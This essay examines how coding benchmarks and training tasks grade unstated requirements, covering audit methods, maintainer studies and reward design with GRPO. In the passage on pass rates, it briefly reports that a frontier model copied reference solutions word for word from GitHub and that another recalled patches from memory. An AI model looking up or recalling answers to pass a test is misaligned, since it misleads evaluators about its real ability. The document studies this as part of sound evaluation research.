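Suppose different people wrote the two halves of the weather library. When a station has no data, functions that return measurements always return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", while functions that return forecasts always raise a `NoDataError`. An issue asks for a function, `forecast_miss`, that subtracts the library's forecast temperature for a given day from the temperature the station measured. The function will go in a new file that uses both halves.

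The hidden test removes the day's measurement, calls the function, and checks that the result is `None`.

A defender of the test would argue that the missing item is a measurement and the library represents missing measurements as `None`, so the new function only has to pass that value on. But anyone who calls `forecast_miss` is working with forecasts, and their program probably already catches `NoDataError`. If the program receives `None` instead and tries to average it with other results, it will crash with a less helpful message. Both engineers can cite a consistent convention, and neither half of the library is obviously closer to the new code.

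Running the task many times would not settle the matter, because Zhu and colleagues found that an agent's choice can depend on which files hold the examples. If 18 of 20 agents returned `None` here, they might have done so only because they had opened the measurement code last.

The test can still fairly reject some patches, such as one that returns zero when there is no measurement, because users would think the forecast had been perfect. Both halves of the library avoid presenting missing data as a number, so an engineer has good reason to do the same. A fair test would accept either `None` or `NoDataError` and fail anything else.

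The original assertion that the result is `None` would be fair if the issue asked for the new figure to appear in a monthly report that the library already produces, and that report printed a dash wherever a function returns `None` and stopped if a function raised an error. An engineer who read the report's code would see that raising `NoDataError` would stop the whole report because of one missing measurement.

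## How to check whether engineers would infer a requirement

Arguing through the evidence for a single assertion, as with `forecast_miss`, takes too long to repeat for each of 2,000 tasks. The person arguing may also be wrong about what other engineers would do. Auditors have therefore developed four ways to check whether engineers would infer a requirement.

| Method | What the checker does | What it can show |
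|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Reads the task, its tests and the reference patch, then scores the tests for fairness | Whether experienced people think the tests reject good solutions |
| Repository inspection | Searches the project for evidence of what the tests require | Whether that evidence exists |
| Witness patch | Writes a working fix that differs from the reference patch in one detail, then runs the tests | Whether the tests depend on that detail |
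| Blind re-implementation | Solves the task without having seen the tests or the reference patch | What at least one solver makes of the evidence |

### Expert rating

For its 2024 screening of SWE-bench, OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python well. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, and candidates had to pass a test based on those labels. Three developers then rated each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating, so one serious objection was enough to remove a task.

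Keeping the most severe of the annotators' ratings makes it less likely that a fault is missed. To notice that an assertion is unfair, an annotator usually has to think of a good solution that fails it, which is easy to overlook. If each annotator has a 50% chance of spotting a given fault, three independent annotators will all miss it 12.5% of the time, while a majority vote would miss it 50% of the time. But one annotator's mistaken objection is also enough to remove a task.

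Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, described the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, as having "a relatively low error rate". In February 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Another team rechecked every fault they reported. More than half of the 138 tasks had serious faults, although all had passed the first screening.

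The later audit looked where faults were likely, and it used more reviewers. If each reviewer has the same 50% chance of spotting a fault, six independent reviewers would all miss it only 1.6% of the time. More reviewers also make more mistaken objections, which is presumably why OpenAI added the recheck.

The first screening also had a weakness that extra annotators wouldn't fix. OpenAI told annotators to study the pull request before they rated anything, and showed them the reference patch again before they rated the tests. Someone who has just read a patch that adds `get_annotation` may find the name natural and forget that `get_type_hint` would have worked as well. The rating scale let through tests that reject only "unusual" solutions, and almost any alternative can look unusual to someone who has seen the answer.

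Annotators also disagreed a good deal. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement in OpenAI's published ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the clarity of the issue (0.21 elsewhere in the paper).

They then tried the same rubric on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym. Their seven annotators were software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional experience. Two of them rated each task, and the team met at least weekly to discuss disagreements. Over seven weeks and about 882 hours of work, agreement never reached 0.67, the level they considered acceptable. Weekly agreement on the tests ranged from slightly below zero to 0.39.

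Familiarity with the project seemed to affect agreement about the tests. Agreement was relatively high in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a data-validation library the team had already discussed in depth. It was lowest in the week they reached SQLGlot, which works with database queries and was much less familiar to them. The team had allowed up to two hours to get to know each new project. That is close to the "few hours" a competent newcomer might have, so the standard may be harder to apply than it sounds.

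The two researchers on Zhang and colleagues' team reached a kappa of 0.89, but they had an easier question because they judged one marked assertion at a time. OpenAI's annotators had to imagine the reasonable solutions and then decide whether *all* of them would pass a whole set of tests. The researchers' higher agreement suggests that an auditor should ask about each assertion separately.

### Repository inspection

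A reviewer who relies on a general impression of a project can miss a rule in its contribution guide, but coding agents can search the whole repository. OpenAI used them this way in its July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then investigated each flagged task several times independently. They could read the repository, run its tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. A researcher read the summaries of these investigations and made the final decision on each task. The audit identified 200 broken tasks.

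Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed an initial judgment from the statement, the tests and the reference patch before consulting the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks. Their judgments overlapped with the agents' on the type of fault in 74% of cases.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both groups started from the same 286 tasks, so neither would have caught a fault that the filter had missed in the other 445. The engineers could also revise their first impressions after reading the automated analysis. However, the gap between 200 and 249 may have little to do with inferability. The groups differed most on tests that were too weak, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, a difference of about 39 tasks.

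A program can do part of the search without judgment. Zhang and colleagues used a script to check whether the repository already contained each name that appears in the tests or the reference patch but not in the issue. It also collected the code that the reference patch edits, the functions that call it or that it calls, and similar code elsewhere. For pylint-4551, such a check would find `get_visibility` in the old code but not `get_annotation`.

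If a name doesn't appear in the repository, a requirement to use it needs some other support. Finding a name or message there shows that engineers could have discovered it, but doesn't establish that it was the right one to use. Moto, for example, has various messages for missing resources.

Inspecting agents, like OpenAI's annotators, normally know the answer they are looking for. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that avoids this. An agent explores the repository as it was before the fix, with the history removed, and lists what a correct patch must do. It never sees the tests, and all it learns about the reference patch is its length in lines. It is instructed to write only criteria that any correct implementation could meet.

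Gerek and colleagues built the system to grade patches without running them, but an auditor could also compare its list with the hidden tests. An assertion that matches nothing on the list is worth checking, though the agent may have overlooked the requirement. A match is less informative, because the model may remember the project's later code. The researchers also chose the agent's instructions partly for how well the resulting scores matched the benchmark's test results, which could bias the list toward what such tests check. Among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the reference patch still scored higher.

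Reading code and tests doesn't reveal every fault. In one audit, Dan and colleagues compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference patch, without executing anything, and flagged 161 tasks. A second audit examined the failed attempts of four agent configurations and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed. Some faults showed only when an agent wrote a sensible solution and the tests rejected it.

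### Witness patches

An auditor can have a model write such a solution deliberately instead of waiting for an agent to write one by chance. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for this in their audit of SWE-Gym. The procedure had five steps.

1. Each model reads the statement, the discussion under the issue, the hidden tests, the reference patch and the evidence collected from the repository. It rates the task 0 if no assertion could reject a correct patch, 1 if it is unsure, and 2 or more if it can name a reasonable alternative that an assertion would reject.
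2. If both models rate the task 0, the audit clears it without running anything.
3. Otherwise, each model writes a witness patch, which follows the statement but differs from the reference patch in the suspect detail, and runs the hidden tests on it.
4. If both models gave a rating of at least 2, the audit normally records a fault when the tests reject a witness that its own author considers reasonable.
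5. If the models disagreed or either was unsure, each reviews the other's witness and they debate once. The audit records a fault if at least one of them still upholds it.

In the Moto task about removing a permission, both witnesses raised `ResourceNotFoundException` but wrote their own messages, and both failed when the test compared the message.

If an auditor misreads a test and wrongly believes it would reject an alternative, running the witness reveals the mistake. It also helps show that the witness isn't simply broken. Of the witnesses behind the recorded faults, 98.3% passed every pass-to-pass test, and 92.1% also passed every fail-to-pass test that contained no suspect assertion. The models never saw how often agents had solved a task, so they couldn't treat a low pass rate as a sign of unfairness.

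Zhang and colleagues checked the reliability of the audit in several ways.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the two models flagged the same tasks, out of 2,001 | κ = 0.80 |
| Flagged assertions that both human annotators considered open | 33 of 45 |
| Unflagged assertions that each human annotator considered open | 3 of 30 and 1 of 30 |
| Tasks sent to cross-review and debate that the models then cleared | 171 of 374 |
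| Randomly chosen cleared tasks in which a second, fuller check recorded a fault | 2 of 79 |

"Open" means that neither the statement nor the repository settled what the assertion checked. The audit seems to miss few unfair assertions, since the second check found a fault in only 2.5% of the cleared tasks. It is more likely to flag a fair assertion than to miss an unfair one. For 12 of the 45 flagged assertions, at least one of the two people thought the evidence settled what was checked.

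The weak point is that someone has to judge whether a witness is reasonable, meaning that a competent engineer could defend it. Running the test can't show this. Suppose a witness for the weather library names its function `fetch_wind`, and the hidden test calls `get_wind_speed`. The witness fails, which proves that the test depends on the name. It would fail in the same way if the library's guide prescribed `get_wind_speed`, but then the witness would be wrong and the test fair.

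The debates show how much this decision matters. When each model had to consider the other's witness, the models cleared 46% of the debated tasks. Their ratings had already disagreed or been unsure on most of these tasks, so the share would probably be lower elsewhere. But of the 963 faults that both models confirmed, 878 came through the fourth step, in which each model judged only its own witness. In 810 of those 878, both witnesses failed at least one of the same tests, so it is unlikely that one model had merely written a bad patch, but both could have overlooked the same convention.

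In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) face this problem when they write new tests to expose bad patches that pass the old ones. They count requirements that follow implicitly from the task and the repository's documented behaviour as part of the task, but concede that the boundary of what a task requires is "not always sharp".

Execution may also change fewer verdicts than expected. Claude's initial rating alone matched the final verdict on 91.0% of tasks, and GPT's on 94.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the ratings decided which tasks the audit cleared without running anything. The full audit cost at least $1.30 per task for the models alone. An auditor with little money could still use a single model's rating to find suspect assertions and use witnesses only for those.

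### Blind re-implementation

Someone who writes a witness knows the reference patch and deliberately departs from it, so the witness shows that an alternative exists but not that an engineer would come up with it. An auditor can find out what engineers would do by giving them the statement and the repository and having them solve the task.

Dan and colleagues used this method to check their repairs to SWE-Bench Pro. Twenty-three contracted engineers, each working in a language they wrote professionally, spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks the audits had flagged. When a task's instruction left out something a test required, they added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then implemented the edited instruction. The edit entered the benchmark only if that implementation passed the hidden tests.

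This check makes sense for a repaired task because it catches instructions that still leave out something essential. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 make similar blind attempts at some of their repaired tasks, and removed two tasks because an attempt still failed a suspect assertion. But both teams were checking whether an improved statement was sufficient. To check whether engineers would infer an unstated requirement, a team would need to give them the original statement, and one success would then show much less.

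In the invented example of the 20 engineers, six called their function `get_wind_speed`. If an auditor had asked only one of them to solve the task, the solution would have had a 30% chance of passing, and a pass might have led the auditor to conclude that the name was inferable. If five engineers each had an independent 30% chance of choosing that name, all five would choose it only about 0.2% of the time (0.3<sup>5</sup>).

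More generally, if a share *q* of competent engineers would meet the requirement, the chance that *n* independent solvers all meet it is *q<sup>n</sup>*. If all *n* do, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *q* below 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. This bound is 5% after one success, 55% after five, and 74% after ten. To rule out shares below 90%, the auditor would need 29 successes in a row.

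A blind solver's failure can be more informative than a success. A requirement is idiosyncratic if the test rejects even one correct patch, so a single blind solver is enough if their patch fails only on the disputed detail and they can defend their choice. Their patch is then a counterexample, and they did not write it to prove the test unfair. The auditor still has to hear the defence, because the solver may not have read the guide.

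The case that engineers wouldn't infer a requirement is even stronger when several solvers agree with each other but not with the test. Gerek and colleagues describe an example in django-16667, a task from SWE-bench Verified. Of 15 submitted patches, 13 made the same kind of fix, but none of the 15 passed because the test required a return value that the task statement didn't give. If 13 of 15 engineers had independently made the same kind of fix, it would be hard to argue that the evidence pointed to the test's answer.

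However, coding agents are less independent than separately recruited engineers because they learn from much of the same public code. Zhu and colleagues' four agents nearly always chose the same style when they had no examples to follow. Patches from 15 agents may therefore represent far fewer than 15 separate opinions. Agreement, even among people, also does not show that a requirement is binding.

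The main obstacle to using several human solvers is the time they need. OpenAI's annotators estimated that 77.8% of SWE-bench tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, not counting time spent getting to know the project. Even at one hour per solution, having five people solve every task in SWE-Gym would take more than 12,000 hours. It would be more realistic to use human solvers only where the quicker methods disagree.

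### Why a pass rate can't settle the question

Benchmark builders usually have records of agents attempting each task, but these records are not a reliable substitute for a blind test. If most agents pass, that doesn't prove the requirement was inferable, and if none do, that doesn't prove only the test's author knew it.

Every agent can fail a task because it is difficult. Wang and colleagues found no mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 20 of the 34 tasks that no agent on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had solved. They point out that the link between mismatches and low pass rates is not evidence that mismatches cause low pass rates.

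Zhang and colleagues' human check separates difficulty from missing information more directly. Each of their 30 unflagged assertions came from a task that the audit had kept, and was the one that the small model's failed patches failed most often there. One annotator judged that the evidence settled what 27 of these assertions checked, and the other judged the same of 29, so the model got these wrong even though it had the information it needed.

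Whether a task counts as "never solved" also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how large its budget is. When the same researchers gave the small model 16 more attempts and a larger budget on tasks it had failed eight times, it solved some of them. The audit had found tests that reject correct fixes in 34.4% of the newly solved tasks, compared with 79.2% of those that remained unsolved. Eight failures were therefore a useful warning that a task might be unfair, but not proof, and some of the tasks the model later solved were unfair too.

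Adding the missing detail and measuring again, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Moto task, is better evidence, but it doesn't show that nobody could have found the detail. If a model fails because it never opened the contribution guide, copying the relevant rule into the statement will also raise its score, even though the rule was already inferable from the guide.

Success is just as ambiguous, because a model may remember the answer, as GPT-5.2 did with the `edit_only` parameter in django-14725. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, the model noted that the code was a development version of Django 4.1 and might predate the parameter, and decided to implement it. Django's release notes list `edit_only` as new in 4.1. The model had worked out which version it was editing and added a parameter it remembered from the finished release, which an engineer at the time could not have done.

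Judged by pass rate alone, all 31 of the "almost impossible" tasks that GPT-5.2 solved would count as evidence that the requirements were inferable. Some requirements may have been inferable from a clue the reviewers missed, and a few solutions may have been lucky guesses. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could reproduce the reference patch for another Django task, django-11451, from a short piece of the issue text, including the file, the method and the exact condition the patch added. A model that has memorized a patch this well can pass a test for any name or message in it.

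Agents can also look the answer up. Before Dan and colleagues cut off network access, a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A model may still remember a fix from its training data, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models they tested.

If the weather library were a public project, a model might pass by remembering the original code instead of inferring the naming convention from the repository. An auditor could check for this by renaming all the library's `get_` functions to `read_`, updating the code that calls them, and running the model again. A model that was following the repository would now probably begin the new function's name with `read_`. If it still wrote `get_wind_speed`, its earlier pass would be little evidence that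 the repository had implied that name.

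## The case for leaving inferable conventions unstated in training tasks

Even with good evidence that engineers would infer a requirement, a task builder still has to decide whether to put it in the task statement. Stating it makes the grading easier to defend. The argument for leaving it out of training tasks runs as follows:

1. People who use coding agents leave their projects' conventions unstated.
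2. Following those conventions is part of doing the work well.
3. Agents learn to look for conventions only if their training tasks require it.
4. Training tasks should therefore leave inferable conventions out of the statement and still grade them.

The argument doesn't apply to idiosyncratic requirements. An agent that searched scikit-learn's repository for the exact text of the new warning would find nothing, so testing for that text can't train the agent to search.

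### What users leave out

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the best public record of what people ask coding agents to do. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had agreed to log their work. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) took the first request from each session in an earlier release of SWE-chat, kept the 718 that asked for a change to software, and compared them with 1,229 task statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

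A model sorted the contents of each request into categories such as the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce a bug and the user's environment. 88% of the real requests contained only the problem, or the problem and a little extra such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements.

These categories come from GitHub's standard issue templates, and none of them covers project conventions. The study shows that real requests are sparse, but it doesn't count how many omit a convention. Still, one of Kim and colleagues' sample requests, "Server crashes on empty input, fix it", doesn't mention the project's error-handling rules.

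The user may have written those rules down elsewhere, for example in a CLAUDE.md file. This supports the argument, because the convention is missing from the request but easy to find. A training task modelled on real use should therefore keep such files in the repository.

Users do pass on some of what they know. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) studied developers working with the coding agent Cursor. Those who handed over a whole issue at once included expert knowledge in 47% of their prompts for code changes, compared with 64% for those who worked through the issue in steps.

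Kim and colleagues also rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests and gave them to seven models. The models' solve rate fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. Casual wording made little difference by itself. For bug fixes, the description of the desired behaviour mattered most. Removing it lowered the solve rate of four models by 8.0 points on average. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and any additional information had together lowered it by only 1.8 points.

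Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overestimate how well agents handle realistic requests. But they shortened the statements without changing what counted as a solution. If the original statement gave a function's return value and the short version doesn't, a test of that value may reject a reasonable fix, so some of the lost points could be false negatives. Users' brevity is a reason to omit details that an agent can infer from the repository, but it doesn't justify shortening a statement and keeping every test.

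### What maintainers expect

If conventions matter to good work, maintainers should reject some patches that pass the tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checked this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The main analysis covers the patches that had passed the hidden tests.

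The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without being told which patches came from people. Their projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Measured this way, the models scored an average of 24 points lower than on the hidden tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

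METR's data don't show how many of these rejections concerned conventions. For each rejected patch, the maintainers gave one main reason: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. The last category combines wordy code and bad style with failure to follow the project's standards. Some of the rejected patches worked, since METR notes that the main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that more patches failed only on quality. Others passed the tests but didn't fix the problem.

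METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which removed one common convention from the review. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor could have revised the patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems.

Yu, Wang and colleagues looked more closely at what reviewers ask for in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026). They used a language model to extract design constraints, such as which errors a function should catch, from code-review discussions, and left out simple style rules. People then checked which constraints applied to which tasks, leaving 1,787 constraints for 495 tasks. Three models voted on whether each patch met them.

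On the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three agents passed the tests at least 70% of the time, but their patches met every applicable constraint on only 33% to 43% of the tasks. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to meeting the constraints, with an association of at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of Yu and colleagues' examples is a Django bug that produced duplicate database results. A contributor fixed it by calling `distinct()`, and the project accepted the patch because it passed the tests. Developers later reverted it after finding that it didn't handle duplicates properly with PostgreSQL. Nearly ten years passed before another contributor solved the problem with `Exists()`. When they gave the task to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, Yu and colleagues found that it also used `distinct()` and passed the benchmark's tests.

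This is good evidence that passing the tests isn't enough, but an agent might not have been able to infer the better design. The reviewers compared `distinct()`, `Exists()` and a third option in a discussion outside the repository. Some of the other constraints also come from the review of the pull request that supplied the task. Like the wording of scikit-learn's warning, such a constraint may not have existed yet at the point where the agent starts work.

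### Conventions that agents could have found

He and colleagues tested agents on conventions for which the repository does contain evidence. In each of the 121 tasks in their benchmark, RepoNormBench, the agent adds a feature to one of six Python projects. Functional tests check the feature, and separate checks cover the project's conventions, about eight per task. The researchers took these conventions from the projects' documentation, configuration, code and tests, and recorded whether each task description mentioned them.

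They ran three small models with and without the collection of rules that their system, RepoNorm, had inferred from each repository. The models followed the conventions that the task description omitted at these rates:

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.1% | 61.3% | 9.2 | 17.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 50.1% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 11.3% |
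| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.4% | 49.7% | 6.3 | 14.6% |

Without help, the models broke about half of the unstated conventions. A generated guide to how each project works made hardly any difference. RepoNorm's rules helped more, but they left out many of the relevant conventions, so a complete list would probably help even more.

The unaided models followed 88% to 96% of the conventions about how the code behaves, such as keeping public interfaces compatible, but only 25% to 34% of those about tests, documentation, changelog entries, formatting and other parts of a contribution. These figures include conventions that the task description did mention.

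Qwen's patch to Jinja's `groupby` filter lacked a changelog entry but met the contribution guide's other requirements. Qwen wrote tests for the filter's synchronous and asynchronous versions, updated its documentation and noted the version in which its behaviour changed.

DeepSeek left the repair for surrogates out of Tiktoken's new chunked encoding, a more serious omission than Jinja's missing changelog entry. Surrogates are halves of a two-part code for characters such as emoji, and the underlying encoder can't accept them. A maintainer could add the changelog entry in a minute, but Tiktoken's users might discover the missing repair only when their programs crashed.

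The main limitation is that He and colleagues tested small, cheap models on fairly small projects. Larger models may follow more conventions unprompted.

### Do agents learn to look only if they have to?

The third premise follows from how reinforcement learning uses rewards. Suppose an agent gets a feature working in 60% of its attempts and opens the contribution guide in 20%, and that the two are independent. The guide contains a rule that the agent follows if and only if it has read the guide.

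If the task statement repeats the rule, the model earns the reward 60% of the time whether or not it opens the guide, so the reward does not favour opening it. If the statement omits the rule and a hidden test checks it, the model still succeeds 60% of the time when it opens the guide but always fails when it doesn't, so training should make opening the guide more common.

This works only if the agent already opens the guide sometimes. If it does so in 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts earns the reward is 1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.2)<sup>8</sup>, or about 64%. If it opened the guide in only 2% of attempts, the chance would be about 9%. In most rounds, all eight attempts would then score 0, and the agent would learn nothing about where to look.

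The premise is plausible, but the studies above didn't test it. None of them trained one model on tasks that stated conventions and another on the same tasks with the conventions left out. He and colleagues supplied their rules only while the agents worked, and didn't train any models.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Training that rewarded agents for passing functional tests and ignored their changelogs would explain the gap between behavioural and contribution conventions. But the gap could also arise because behaviour is easier to see in neighbouring code, or because agents assume somebody else maintains the changelog.

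Other results suggest that agents can pick up conventions without specially designed tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents nearly always copied a style that the whole codebase shared, without being told to. This habit probably didn't come from a deliberate mixture of unstated but graded conventions in their training.

Agents also break rules they have been told about. When Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant design constraints and asked them to revise their patches, the share of patches with a violation fell by at most 6.35 percentage points, and more than 30% still had one. Such agents may need to practice applying conventions at least as much as finding them, and tasks that state the conventions could provide that practice.

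A direct test would need three groups of models trained on the same tasks. The first would see the conventions in the task statement and lose reward for breaking them. The second would lose reward for breaking the same conventions without seeing them. The third would neither see the conventions nor lose reward for breaking them. Researchers could then compare how often each group followed unstated conventions in repositories it had never seen. If the second group did no better than the first, leaving the conventions unstated would have added nothing to the benefit of grading them.

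### The cost of stating too much

A task builder who tries to state every requirement can end up describing the solution. When Dan and colleagues audited SWE-Bench Pro's task statements, they treated a very wordy requirements section as a warning sign, because such sections often transcribed the reference patch. Some statements described the patch file by file, and others copied expected values from the hidden tests.

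An agent can solve such a task without deciding where the fix belongs or how it should work, so training would reward it for carrying out someone else's design.

Dan and colleagues recorded "solution leakage" as the main defect in 22 of the 731 tasks. They repaired 18 and discarded the other four. Leakage may have affected other tasks too, because they counted each task only under its main defect. But leakage is hard to judge. Of the 45 tasks that stayed unchanged after engineers rejected a reported fault, 26 had been reported for leakage.

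To avoid new leaks, the engineers who repaired the statements described the behaviour that the hidden tests check but not how the reference patch implements it. Under a similar rule for conventions, the Jinja statement could ask for a changelog entry without revealing anything about how to extend `groupby`. Stating a convention therefore usually does much less harm than leaking a fix, and the main harm is that the agent loses a reason to open the contribution guide.

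Stating every convention could also teach the agent the wrong lesson. Tasks in RepoNormBench have about eight conventions each, so a complete statement would read like a checklist. An agent trained on thousands of such checklists might learn that it can safely ignore any convention that isn't listed, but most real users don't provide a list.

### Users can answer questions

Someone might object that hidden tests are a poor imitation of users who leave things unstated. A user can answer a question or ask for a correction, but a failed test only sets the reward to zero, without showing the agent which requirement it missed.

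Real users often correct coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The most common type of user, which they call the "expert nitpicker", has a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

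These figures support the objection, since much of what users want evidently emerges after the first attempt. But each correction takes the user's time, and the user has to notice the fault first. A Jinja maintainer would probably notice a missing changelog entry, but a Tiktoken user could easily accept the chunking feature and run into the surrogate error months later. The sessions come from early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, so other users may be less demanding or less watchful.

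Asking is also the wrong response to many inferable conventions. A contributor who asked Jinja's maintainers whether to add a changelog entry would probably get a link to the contribution guide. Questions are more useful when the contributor can't infer the answer from the repository, as with the wording of a new warning or the choice between removing an argument and making it work. The objection therefore applies most strongly to idiosyncratic requirements, which are outside the case for leaving inferable conventions unstated.

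Builders can also let agents ask questions during a task. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a vague description of a program to build from scratch and lets it question a simulated user. The simulated user answers from a fixed record of the omitted requirements, so it can't invent new ones. In one example, the description specifies a file parser without listing all the formats or edge cases, and the agent can ask for sample inputs and outputs.

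Across six models, agents given a vague description did better when they asked questions, but still not as well as agents given a complete description. Agents that uncovered more of the requirements didn't necessarily pass more tests, because they often failed to turn the answers into a coherent program. Building a whole program is harder than patching an existing one, so agents might make better use of answers in ordinary repository tasks.

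A simulated user could make training on incomplete statements fairer if the record contains every detail the tests check. It would also let a builder reward agents for looking up what they can find in the repository and asking the user about the rest. Baumann and colleagues mention two newer benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, that base simulated users on their recorded sessions.

### A small fault can cost the whole reward

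The objection that all-or-nothing grading exaggerates small faults is harder to answer. A working `groupby` patch without a changelog entry would earn the same 0 as a patch that broke the filter, though no maintainer would consider them equally bad.

Requiring a patch to pass both functional tests and convention checks could remove most of the reward on RepoNormBench. DeepSeek, working without RepoNorm's rules, passed the functional tests on 72 of the 121 tasks, but it also passed every applicable convention check on only four of those. Under a combined score, the other 68 working patches would have received no reward. Qwen's successes would have fallen from 54 to three, and Gemini's from 37 to one.

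With so few successes, an agent would have little to learn from, for the same reason as when it almost never opens the guide. The results also wouldn't distinguish patches that fail on one convention from patches that don't work at all.

However, tests also miss some larger faults. METR repeated its comparison with a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the hidden tests. The gap includes patches that didn't fix the issue, so it doesn't show how serious broken conventions were on their own.

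The fourth step of the argument requires training to grade conventions, but not to combine them with the feature in one pass-or-fail score. A builder could score the two separately, as He and colleagues do in their evaluation. Suppose a working patch earns 0.8 plus 0.2 times the share of conventions it follows, while a patch that doesn't work earns 0. A working patch that followed seven of eight conventions would earn 0.975. The agent would still gain by adding the changelog entry, but forgetting it would no longer cancel the reward for a working filter.

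A fixed penalty for every convention would still be crude, because it would also deduct only 0.025 for the missing surrogate repair in Tiktoken. The builder could put that check among the functional tests, since without the repair the new feature fails on text that the library otherwise accepts.

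## The case for stating every graded requirement, and the rules now in use

A task builder can avoid arguments about what an agent should have worked out by writing every graded requirement into the task statement. The case for doing this starts from the widely accepted principle that a reward should depend only on what the agent could know. If two patches solve the same problem and only one earns the reward, it should be because that patch is better, not because it happened to match a detail that neither author could have known.

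Someone who wants to leave inferable conventions unstated can accept this principle, because an agent can by definition work out an inferable convention. They dispute the next step in the argument, that people and models are unreliable judges of what is inferable. A builder who trusts their own judgment will sometimes leave out a detail that the repository doesn't settle, and good patches will then score 0. If the task statement contains everything the tests check, nobody has to judge what is inferable.

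One example comes from Cookiecutter, a tool that creates software projects from templates. A user reported that if a hook (a script that a template runs during the process) failed while Cookiecutter was overwriting an existing folder, Cookiecutter deleted all the files. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests cover a different failure, in which the template uses an undefined variable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Arctic-SWE* that a patch that fixed only the hook failure passed one test and earned no reward.

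An engineer could argue either that losing the user's files is the same bug whatever triggers it, or that the user asked only about hooks. Liu and colleagues made this disagreement irrelevant by extending the issue statement to cover any failure after Cookiecutter starts creating the project folder.

Unreliable judgments also matter less if most of the mistakes are harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, needless flags were more common than missed faults. If a builder states every flagged requirement, a needless flag just saves the agent some searching, so only the missed faults do damage.

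But small error rates add up. If a task grades three unstated conventions and each has an independent 5% chance of being open, about 14% of such tasks will reject some correct patches. With five or six, the average in RepoNormBench, the share rises to about 25%.

Stating requirements also takes judgment, because the wording must not give away the solution. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair 588 SWE-Gym tasks by adding the missing requirement to the task statement. Only 184 of the repairs passed their checks, which included using two models to detect leaked solutions. Conventions such as adding a changelog entry would probably be easier to state without giving away the solution.

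### How a wording test changes what a model learns

Zhang and colleagues trained their small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. The model attempts the same task eight times. If attempt *i* earns reward *R<sub>i</sub>* and the average reward across the group of eight is *R̄*, the attempt's advantage is *A<sub>i</sub>* = *R<sub>i</sub>* − *R̄*. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it did in those with a negative one. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of each advantage but not its sign.

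The model learns only from groups with mixed rewards, because if all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is 0.

In one group for pandas-53409, the task about deprecating literal JSON text in `read_json`, all eight patches added a warning. Two reproduced pandas's own warning text and passed. Four others failed only the test that checks this text. The average reward was 0.25.

| Patches in the group | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the test ignored the wording |
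|---|---|---|---|
| Two that reproduced pandas's text | 1 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Four that failed only the test of the text | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Two that failed for other reasons | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The last column assumes that all four patches in the middle row would pass if the test didn't check the wording. Most such patches did pass when the researchers removed that check.

With the wording check, GRPO discourages those four patches as strongly as the two that failed for other reasons. It reinforces the two copies three times as strongly as it would without the check.

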